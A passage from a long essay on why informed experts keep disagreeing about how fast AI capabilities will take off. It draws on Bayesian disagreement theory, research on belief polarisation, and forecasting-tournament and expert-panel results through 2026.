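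More smooth years would not show which of them is reading the record correctly. Tom gave this run of ten smooth years a 35% chance and Nadia gave it 17%, so a neutral observer's odds that Tom is right should about double. Even a century of smooth years would no more than double those odds, because Nadia soon becomes as confident of smooth progress as Tom.

Nadia and Tom never question their own reading of the evidence. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, proved that even people who do question theirs, and whose readings are almost the same, may not come to agree. In their main example, two people watch an endless series of signals, each pointing to A or to B. Suppose Ann is almost certain that the signals are right 70% of the time, give or take half a percentage point, and Ben is almost certain that they are right 72% of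 the time, with the same margin. Each allows a tiny chance that the signals mean nothing and could come in any proportion.

If 70% of the signals point to A, Ann concludes that A is true. Ben's theory excludes that proportion, so he decides that the signals are uninformative and returns to his prior. If their priors for A were one third and two thirds, they end up at least about a third apart whatever proportion they observe, however small their doubts about the signals were. Before the signals arrive, each expects to learn the truth and expects the other not to.

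Ben's reaction can be sensible. Acemoglu and colleagues compare it to looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a programme, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest the instruments were faulty.

Whether experts who share their evidence end up agreeing depends on the kind of doubt they have. Disagreement can last if they give surprising proportions of signals a small but not negligible chance, but not if that chance falls very quickly as the proportions become more surprising, as it does in the tails of a bell curve. The doubts about takeoff aren't tiny, because nobody has seen a fast takeoff or measured how often smooth progress comes before one.

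Doubt about how to read the evidence also limits how confident anyone should become. Suppose Nadia gives Tom's reading a 10% chance of being right. After ten smooth years, her odds on slow takeoff are just under 10:1 (a probability of about 91%) instead of 357:1. More smooth years could never raise the odds above 10:1, because if Tom is right, a fast takeoff would produce the same record.

### May rational people have different priors?

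The economist John Harsanyi thought that rational people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann remarked that his theorem could count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily". But such people may suspect each other of systematic errors, so he didn't consider the matter settled.

Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people break the standards of reasoning they apply to others, usually without noticing. We criticise others for believing without evidence that they reason better than everyone else, yet most of us seem to assume it about ourselves. In surveys they cite, 94% of professors considered themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten in their field. This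 assumption, combined with accidents such as mood or how we first heard of a subject, can produce an endless supply of disagreements.

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) adds an argument about where priors come from. Suppose two astronomers have the same data, but one thinks the universe is finite and the other infinite. Their priors differ for some reason, perhaps genes or upbringing. Hanson asks each astronomer to form a view of the process that produced their priors, as if they did not yet know which prior they had received. He then requires their actual prior to match the beliefs they would reach by starting from that view and learning who received which prior. If the process could just as easily have given each of them the other's prior, whatever the size of the universe, then learning who received which gives no evidence about that size, and neither astronomer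 can justify keeping a different prior from the other. To justify the difference, they would have to believe that their own genes or upbringing were somehow better correlated with the size of the universe than their colleague's.

In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson writes that almost everyone who hears this argument seems persuaded. Yet Yudkowsky, who commented on Hanson's paper with Cowen, later spent years disagreeing with Hanson about AI takeoff.

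Hanson's argument is strong against differences that come from temperament or chance. If Nadia expects gradual change because she is calm by nature, or because she happened to read Christiano before Yudkowsky, neither reason bears on how takeoff will go. But much of what separates an economist from a computer scientist is what they have learned, which counts as information, not as part of the prior. Hanson also doesn't show which prior the astronomers should share, and he allows people to disagree about where their priors came from, so the dispute may shift to that question.

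Aaronson rejects the common prior altogether. He argues that if everyone had the same prior, it would have to be the right one for five-legged extraterrestrials too, and it seems that neither biology nor mathematics could determine what it is. He also thinks Alice can work out what she would believe with Bob's prior without having any reason to adopt his prior. But he doesn't accept that every prior is rational, since "rational" would then mean nothing.

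### One rational answer, or several?

Philosophers have debated a similar question. *Uniqueness* is the view that a body of evidence supports only one rational attitude to a claim, while *permissivism* holds that it sometimes supports more than one.

Roger White defended uniqueness in 2005 with an argument about pills, which *Nothing on my mind* (2019) restates. If your evidence made it equally rational to believe a claim or to reject it, you could take a pill that switched your belief and be just as rational as before. That seems absurd, because the pill has nothing to do with whether the claim is true.

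Miriam Schoenfield replies that people weigh evidence by their own standards, such as how much they value simple theories, and trust those standards to lead them to the truth. That trust gives them a good reason to refuse the pill, even if they admit that someone with other standards could be rational too. Thomas Kelly has pointed out that uniqueness is much harder to believe about exact probabilities than about plain belief, because it would mean that if the evidence supports 31%, then 32% is irrational.

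However, Walker argues in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* that in many philosophical disputes, permissivism can't show that everyone is rationally faultless.

### Should they split the difference?

Whether or not there is one right answer, learning that an equally capable person disagrees with you may be a reason to change your mind. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their own answer, and about as ready to believe the other's. Adam Elga defends the more general view that you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Kelly objects that the two opinions are only part of the evidence. If one friend added up the bill correctly, the figures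 on it still support that friend's answer.

The friends can treat each other as peers because they have done many sums together and know how often each is right, but nobody has a record of predicting takeoffs. Elga also accepts that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about so many related questions that neither regards the other as a peer, in which case his rule doesn't require them to compromise. Similarly, most of the sceptics in the eight-week study would not have changed their views if leading AI safety researchers had changed theirs. But the sceptics' low opinion of those researchers came partly from the dispute itself. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did about equally well on short-term questions, which can be checked, and that gives each side at least some reason to take the other's estimates seriously.

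After ten smooth years, Nadia is at 99.7% and Tom is at 50%. Even people who want to settle on a number between the two have to decide how to choose it.

| Method | Compromise on slow takeoff |
|---|---|
| Average the two probabilities | 75% |
| Take the geometric mean of the two odds | 95% |
| Give each reading of the evidence a 50% chance at the start, then update on the ten years | 67% |

The last method makes the most sense here, because Nadia and Tom would be compromising on what they disagree about. But they can use it only if they have found out what that is, which two experts can't do if they know only each other's final numbers.

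Robert Fogelin argued in 1985 that some disagreements are too deep for argument to resolve. He thought people can argue productively only if they share many background beliefs and ways of settling questions. When their most basic assumptions clash, only persuasion is left. His examples were abortion and affirmative action.

Most of the takeoff dispute isn't deep in Fogelin's sense, because both sides accept the same figures on economic growth and could learn from an experiment on how much AI research depends on computing power. Their choice of reference class comes closer, as does how far they trust a theoretical argument with many steps, which divided sceptics from worried participants in the eight-week study. Even there, they can give each other reasons. For example, Christiano's explanation of AlphaGo also applies to other technologies that attracted little investment, including ones that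 neither side has yet discussed.

Uniqueness is most plausible when people agree on a reference class. If 3% of similar drivers had an accident last year, an insurer needs a special reason to give a new driver a 40% chance of one. For takeoff, Yudkowsky's best-known comparisons are four sudden changes and Christiano's are five gradual ones. Using the share that were sudden, four out of nine, to estimate a 44% chance of a sudden takeoff would be meaningless, because people chose each example for the answer it gives.

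A moderate permissivism therefore seems to fit takeoff best. The evidence doesn't settle which reference class to use, so two experts could reasonably give fast takeoff 20% and 50%. But not every number is reasonable. An expert who knows that informed people interpret the record differently, and can't show that they are wrong, should give their interpretation some probability. That would rule out Nadia's 357:1 and require Tom to move a little towards slow takeoff. Their views would end up closer, though not necessarily the same.

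### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Some people think experts on AI should stop giving single probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star is therefore at least 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the probability could be as high as 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. If you had to give one probability, you might say 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star, but then nobody could tell from your answer that you hadn't seen half the die.

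Lohn applies this to the eight-week study, where the two groups' probabilities of catastrophe differed about 250-fold. He shows that both groups could have had the same small amount of evidence for catastrophe, 0.05% on his scale. The sceptics might also have had a lot of evidence against it, while the worried group might have felt mostly ignorant. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants how strong they thought the evidence was on each side. Lohn recommends asking for this as well as a probability.

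The method has drawbacks, some of which Lohn acknowledges. People have had less practice with these quantities than with probabilities. Also, several rules exist for combining experts' answers, and they can give different results. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and put all the rest on no catastrophe. One popular rule gives 4.2% for both the combined Belief and the combined Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

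Ranges can also be a poor guide to action. In Elga's example, someone gives a claim a probability range of 10% to 80%. They are offered a bet that wins $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, then a second bet with the outcomes reversed. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But each bet looks bad at one end of the range, so someone who judges them one at a time might turn down both. Someone with a single probability would always accept at least one.

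New evidence may not narrow a range either. If that person sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the range moves from 10–80% to about 18–89%, which is slightly wider. Uncertainty about the likelihood ratio widens the range further. A person who starts at exactly 50% for slow takeoff, and can't choose between Nadia's and Tom's readings, has a range of 50–99.7% after ten smooth years. A wide range also overlaps with almost everyone else's, so two experts can appear to agree when neither has learned anything.

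Experts can avoid most of these drawbacks by giving a single probability for making decisions and explaining what it depends on. If Nadia gives Tom's reading a 10% chance of being right, she could report 91% for slow takeoff and add that her figure would be 99.7% if she were sure of her own reading and 50% if she were sure of his.

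## Are informed readers who do not move stubborn or sensible?

Two experts can share their evidence, reason well and still disagree, but that doesn't mean everyone who keeps their view is reasoning well. An informed reader may finish an essay on takeoff with the same probability as before for at least four reasons:

- They had already counted its arguments when they formed their view.
- They judge evidence against their view more harshly than evidence for it.
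- They distrust long chains of reasoning about the future, whatever the conclusion.
- They follow their peers, and their peers haven't moved.

All four explanations predict that an argument readers already know will do little to change their views, so watching people reread old arguments can't show which is right. The explanations differ on what else would change readers' views.

| Explanation | New argument against their view | New argument for their view | New experimental result | Trusted peers change their minds |
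|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already counted the arguments | Moves | Moves | Moves | Moves a little |
| Judges unwelcome evidence harshly | Hardly moves | Moves | Moves if it is welcome | Moves a little |
| Distrusts long reasoning | Hardly moves | Hardly moves | Moves | Moves a little |
| Follows peers | Hardly moves | Hardly moves | Hardly moves | Moves a lot |

### Do opposite sides move apart?

The best-known evidence of biased judgement is an experiment that the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. They picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from a group of 151 students. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had made up. One compared murder rates in 14 states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states where only one of each pair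 had it. One study found that the death penalty deterred murder, and the other found the opposite.

The students first saw only a study's result, then its method and some criticisms. After each step they rated how far their own view had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8. The results alone moved both groups in the same direction. But after reading the details, each group found reasons to discount the study that contradicted its view. By the end, supporters said they were 1.5 points more in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points more against it. Psychologists call it *belief polarisation* when people who disagree see the same mixed evidence and end up further apart.

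But these were the students' own reports of how much they had changed. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reran the experiment online with about 680 people and also asked for their views directly. Some people read one study on each side, while others read two that agreed or two with no clear result. Supporters and opponents who read mixed evidence reported moving further apart, as in 1979, but the views they gave when asked directly did not. Both groups believed slightly more in deterrence than people who had read two inconclusive studies, by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, though among supporters the difference could be chance. Reading two studies in favour of deterrence instead of two against raised belief in it by about a point in both groups.

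Guess and Coppock ran similar experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. Across all three subjects, 23 of their 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information. These are averages, so some individuals may have moved the other way. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* reported in 1996 that polarisation after mixed evidence was real but infrequent. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood tested more than 10,100 people across 52 issues and found no factual correction that made people believe the error more strongly.

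*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock 2021) concludes from many such experiments that opposed groups usually move in the same direction by similar amounts. The changes are small, typically around five percentage points, and a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days. So both sides can respond to every argument they read and still disagree as much as before.

One of Coppock's experiments included 518 policy professionals, among them Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers. They are the closest group in this research to informed readers. Some read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, and the others read no article. On a seven-point scale, the article raised support by 0.52 points among Republican professionals and 0.29 among Democratic ones, though the Democrats' rise could be due to chance. Members of the public who took the same test online moved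 about twice as far, by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats.

A conversation may persuade people more than an article does. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported on more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. When an AI answered a believer's own reasons, belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many of these believers had probably never heard a good answer to their particular reasons, but informed readers of the takeoff debate have already heard many of the answers.

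There is also little evidence that some kinds of people are especially rigid. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who disagreed about whether conservatives resist evidence most, political extremists do, or all groups resist it equally. They considered 44 measures of rigidity and could agree on only one, which was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. In two studies with 6,181 Americans, conservatives and extremists tended to change their beliefs less than other people, but the links were very weak. This is only indirect evidence about people at either end of the AI debate, because the studies looked at extreme political views, not extreme estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe.

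### Is it rational to judge unwelcome evidence harshly?

Although the views of opposed groups rarely move further apart, people do judge unwelcome evidence more harshly. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them and rate them as weaker.

Kelly argues in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* that it can be reasonable to keep a view after hearing an argument against it. He imagines Socrates defending the immortality of the soul to Cebes, who doesn't believe in it. If Cebes rejects the argument merely because he rejects its conclusion, he is a dogmatist, and his beliefs will depend on which side he happened to hear first. But if his disbelief makes him read closely enough to find a real ambiguity in the argument, his objection is as good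 as it would be if a believer had found it. Disbelief in a theory also leads people to look for other explanations of the facts cited for it, and those facts support the theory less once there is a plausible alternative.

Readers can reject only flawed arguments and still end up with a biased view if they find more of the flaws on the side they dislike. Suppose a reader meets ten arguments for fast takeoff and ten for slow takeoff, and five in each set have a serious flaw. The reader finds 80% of the flaws in arguments they dislike and 20% of the flaws in arguments they like. They therefore correctly reject four arguments on the other side and one on their own, which leaves nine arguments for their side and six against it. Kelly thinks people who don't know about this tendency can reasonably trust the arguments they have left. Those who do know about it should become less confident, and that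 includes any informed reader who has studied how people reason.

Jern, Chang and Kemp show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014) that perfectly rational people can move further apart in their beliefs after seeing the same evidence. In their simplest example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that White is winning. One thinks Smith is playing White and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

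One of their models applies this to the death penalty. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime, but only a 20% chance that most experts believe it does. She assumes that studies are right 90% of the time if the experts are right, but only 50% of the time if the experts are wrong, because of their bias. Two studies will then conflict 18% of the time if the experts are right and 50% of the time if they are wrong. So when two studies conflict, Alice becomes more confident that the experts are wrong. Since she thinks they probably don't believe in deterrence, her own belief in it rises from 80% to 88%. Bob makes the same assumptions about studies, but he starts with a 20% chance that deterrence is real and an 80% chance that most experts believe in it, so the same conflict moves him from 20% to 12%.

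However, under the model Alice must also change her mind when the evidence is one-sided. Two studies against deterrence would bring her down to 54%. The model therefore doesn't justify growing more confident after mixed evidence and also refusing to move after evidence that goes entirely against you. Dorst also doubts that polarisation is mostly irrational, but he points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people's beliefs often move in directions they could have predicted, which standard rational models don't allow.

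To test whether people can reason in a similar way to Alice, Jern and his co-authors asked 417 participants to diagnose a patient from two conflicting test results. Among participants reminded that the tests couldn't both be accurate, 43% became more certain of their diagnosis when they should have under the theory, compared with 22% when the results should have made no difference. Many participants still gave the wrong response, so the experiment shows a tendency to reason this way, not a general ability. Jern and his co-authors also don't claim that the students of 1979 reasoned like Alice.

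### Refusing to follow arguments

Alexander describes another kind of unmoved reader in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different history of the ancient world, and thought him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously right, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He went back and forth until he read other cranks, who were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and should believe the professors of archaeology.

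If false arguments in some field seem just as convincing to you as true ones, then finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and it is sound Bayesian reasoning not to change your mind. Alexander thinks most people should ignore clever arguments most of the time, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything. He usually trusts his own reasoning, except about notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. Some sceptics in the eight-week study of AI risk showed a milder form of this distrust when they asked to see AI do something dangerous before relying on a theoretical argument.

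The best argument against applying this policy to takeoff is that there is no expert consensus to defer to. Archaeologists broadly agree about the ancient world and can check their claims against what they dig up, but AI experts disagree about takeoff, and nobody has observed one. A reader who ignores every argument keeps their earlier belief, which probably came from a previous argument or from the people around them. It is hard to see why those sources deserve more trust than a new argument.

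The policy also favors some conclusions over others. Alexander says that people protect themselves by refusing to believe anything that sounds weird, but an accurate description of an unprecedented event may well sound weird beforehand. He admits that although people who follow arguments are more likely to become cranks or even terrorists, only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

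An informed reader can also catch some bad arguments, so when they find an argument convincing, that is at least weak evidence for its conclusion. A reader whose view never changes at all is ignoring that evidence.

At the Harvard event, the people who knew least about the subject were the easiest to persuade. Distrust of argument also fails to explain this, because they had the most reason to doubt their own judgement of the subject and so should have been the hardest to persuade.

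### How much do the experts know?

People can only have taken arguments into account if they know them, and many AI experts don't know the main ones about AI risk. Of the 111 experts Field surveyed, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but his figures imply that 37% knew at least a little about it and others recognised the name.) A third knew nothing even about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue human values and interests, beyond perhaps its name.

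Field's experts tended to see AI either as a tool that people control or as an agent that they may not be able to control. Those more familiar with safety research were more likely to hold the second view. Of those who knew about *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

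These figures only modestly support Field's suggestion that sceptics simply haven't encountered the research. Worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, so worry may lead to familiarity rather than the reverse. About a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and they could account for part of the correlation. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts.

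Most of Field's experts therefore can't tell us why informed readers don't change their views. The sceptics in the eight-week study are better evidence, because they could explain instrumental convergence and still thought catastrophe very unlikely.

### Which explanation fits best?

People who know more about a subject tend to change their views less. This was true at Harvard and among the policy professionals who read about the flat tax, and probably among the readers of Alexander's blog. The simplest explanation is that they had already taken into account most of what they heard or read.

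Harsh judgement of unwelcome evidence would also explain the Harvard pattern if the best-informed listeners had disagreed most with the speaker beforehand, but Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and people's first estimates. Peer influence is harder to rule out, since someone who has followed a subject for years probably has friends and colleagues with settled opinions about it. Coppock treats messages about who supports what as the main exception to his rule that groups change their views in the same direction. For example, news that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support for it among Republican voters and lowers it among Democrats. Sceptics in the eight-week study likewise expected to learn more if superforecasters changed their minds than if AI safety researchers did.

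Most informed readers, then, are probably sensible not to change their view after one more familiar argument. But their probability estimate may still be unreasonable. They may have weighed the arguments years ago with the lopsided scrutiny Kelly describes, or taken their view from friends, and rereading the same arguments won't correct either mistake.

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to show informed readers something new. They could ask people on both sides to list every argument about takeoff they know, then commission arguments that nobody had listed. Each reader would get one of five texts at random: a new argument for fast takeoff, a new argument for slow takeoff, a familiar argument, a fresh experimental result or an unrelated article. Some would also learn, truthfully, that someone respected on their own side had switched views. The researchers could also hide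 equally serious errors in arguments for each side and check whether readers caught more errors in the other side's arguments. Everyone would estimate the probability of fast takeoff before reading, right after reading and a month later.

Such a study would have to be large. If the changes in people's answers have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, researchers need about 400 people per text for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two texts. Five texts would require 2,000 informed readers, and finding them may be harder than finding the new arguments. Giving each person several texts in random order would reduce the number of readers needed, but the effect of one text might carry over to the next.

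## Have events since 2022 moved people whom arguments did not?

AI has advanced quickly since the 2022 tournament, giving both sides of the takeoff dispute a great deal of new evidence. Several groups had recorded their estimates beforehand, which allows a before-and-after comparison. This comparison is less controlled than an experiment because new arguments appeared alongside the events, and nobody can separate their effects.

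### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The tournament had 59 main questions, and the count of 172 apparently treats different dates as separate questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so than experts. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

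| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same improvement in language models lies behind all four results. Counted as a single event, they have a likelihood ratio of just under 3, which would move an observer who had trusted the two groups equally from 50% to about 74% confidence that the experts understood AI better. If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65, and the observer would be 98% sure.

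The superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their better record on AI may partly reflect ordinary enthusiasm for their own field.

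Over all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. People who expect the world to carry on as before do well on such questions, but that expectation would be wrong in a takeoff.

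The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views about long-term risks, so the result doesn't help settle the dispute about extinction. It also doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for such questions, because participants differed little in accuracy and most of the 38 questions had little to do with AI risk.

More answers will come in 2030, but for some questions one answer may be much stronger evidence than the other. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. A yes would therefore favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

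### A panel that answers twice

These scores measure the accuracy of old forecasts, so they can't show whether anyone has changed their mind. To track that, the institute has a newer project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that surveys experts and the public every month. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

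The panel is a different group from those in the 2022 tournament and the eight-week study of AI risk, and it mostly answers different questions, so its results cannot show, for example, that the 11 sceptics in the eight-week study have changed their views.

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists forecast how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average expected level for people who answered both times.

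| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, and the two groups now spread their probabilities over the levels almost identically. The level superforecasters most often chose as likeliest rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026, matching the experts' most common choice. The groups converged more clearly here than in either the tournament or the eight weeks of debate, though the question was easier and the initial gap was much smaller.

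Most individuals changed less than the averages might suggest. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven (roughly 40 people to 29) would occur more than one time in five. One level is a wide margin on this scale, the difference between electricity and agriculture, so the 74% includes people who changed their minds a good deal.

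The public serves as a rough comparison group. They answered the same question twice over the same period and their answers barely changed, so repeating the question doesn't by itself raise answers by 0.39. The superforecasters presumably followed AI news more closely, but they also read more arguments about AI.

Superforecasters now give earlier dates than experts on some questions. The institute asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Someone who holds both of the experts' median views would therefore give only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

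AI also continues to advance faster than the panel expected. In late 2025 the median expert forecast that the best model would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together already solved three, so GPT-5.2's five solutions added only two.

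Something similar happened with the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In spring 2026 the median expert expected this length to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If forecasters repeatedly underestimate AI progress, they could have raised their estimates in advance, so they seem to be reacting to events, but not by enough.

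### What the panel expects from rapid progress

In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's forecasts under two of its scenarios for progress up to 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
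|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

On these figures, someone who thought progress could only be slow or rapid, and who raised the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 50%, would raise their estimate of the risk this century from 4% to 6%. In their written explanations, forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures first, which also divided Carlsmith and Soares.

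Superforecasters now give higher probabilities than experts for smaller harms, a reversal of the earlier pattern. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave 62%. This is weak evidence about their views on extinction, because the gap in the eight-week study also narrowed once the researchers asked about a wider range of harms.

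The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a later survey, which closed on 7 July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Even 10% is well short of the growth in Christiano's slow takeoff. So these experts now expect AI to have a bigger impact than they once did, but most still don't expect a takeoff, fast or slow.

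People have changed their minds more on questions that, unlike takeoff, can be checked regularly against results. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close. AI systems had been solving open mathematical problems, and in August they held five of the top ten places in a forecasting contest against people. He has been working with a company that makes such systems, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the contest's scores are public. A month earlier, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its own benchmark.

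### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win gold there in any year from 2022 to 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. The stake was credibility. If an AI won gold, an observer who had trusted the two men equally could trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano (16/8). Otherwise, the observer could trust Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92/84). Christiano later softened this claim because neither had thought about the question for long. One commenter suggested that a factor of 1.05 would be more accurate if Yudkowsky won.

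Christiano also wrote down beforehand how a gold medal might change his own views.

| Claim | Before | After a gold medal | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 2 |
| Fast takeoff (he wrote "hard takeoff") | 30% | 50% | 2.3 |

His reason for the second change was that a win would suggest progress depends more on how much engineering effort people put into a problem than on the steady scaling of machine learning. But he thought the bet was weak evidence about the deeper dispute, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and it mattered little to the economy. A sudden advance there was compatible with his view that crowded, valuable fields improve gradually.

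Yudkowsky complained that he and Christiano had settled on this question only after he named several events he considered more likely in Christiano's world than in his own. One was world output doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the end was close, when the winnings would be of little use.

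In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes after Christiano confirmed the result. But no AI solved the hardest problem, and Christiano had said that in that case he would shift his view in the same direction, but by less.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result was nearly uninformative because, by bad luck, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had done. Someone who helped choose problems for a similar contest had warned of this in 2022, noting that the 2015 Olympiad would have been unusually easy for machines. When the bet was settled, one reader wrote that they had lost track of what had caused the disagreement.

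Christiano's timelines have certainly shortened. In 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, and by November 2026 he was giving superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nothing slowed development. The two milestones differ, but not enough to account for so large a change. The Olympiad can explain only a small part of it.

### The authors of "AI 2027" change their dates twice

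Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have repeatedly published new forecasts since "AI 2027" appeared in April 2025. Their dates first moved later and then earlier.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Late 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | late 2029 | early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | mid-2028 | earlier by a similar amount |
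| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

Strong AGI here means AI that does virtually everything people can do as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Coding is fully automated when a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Only rows about the same milestone can be compared directly.

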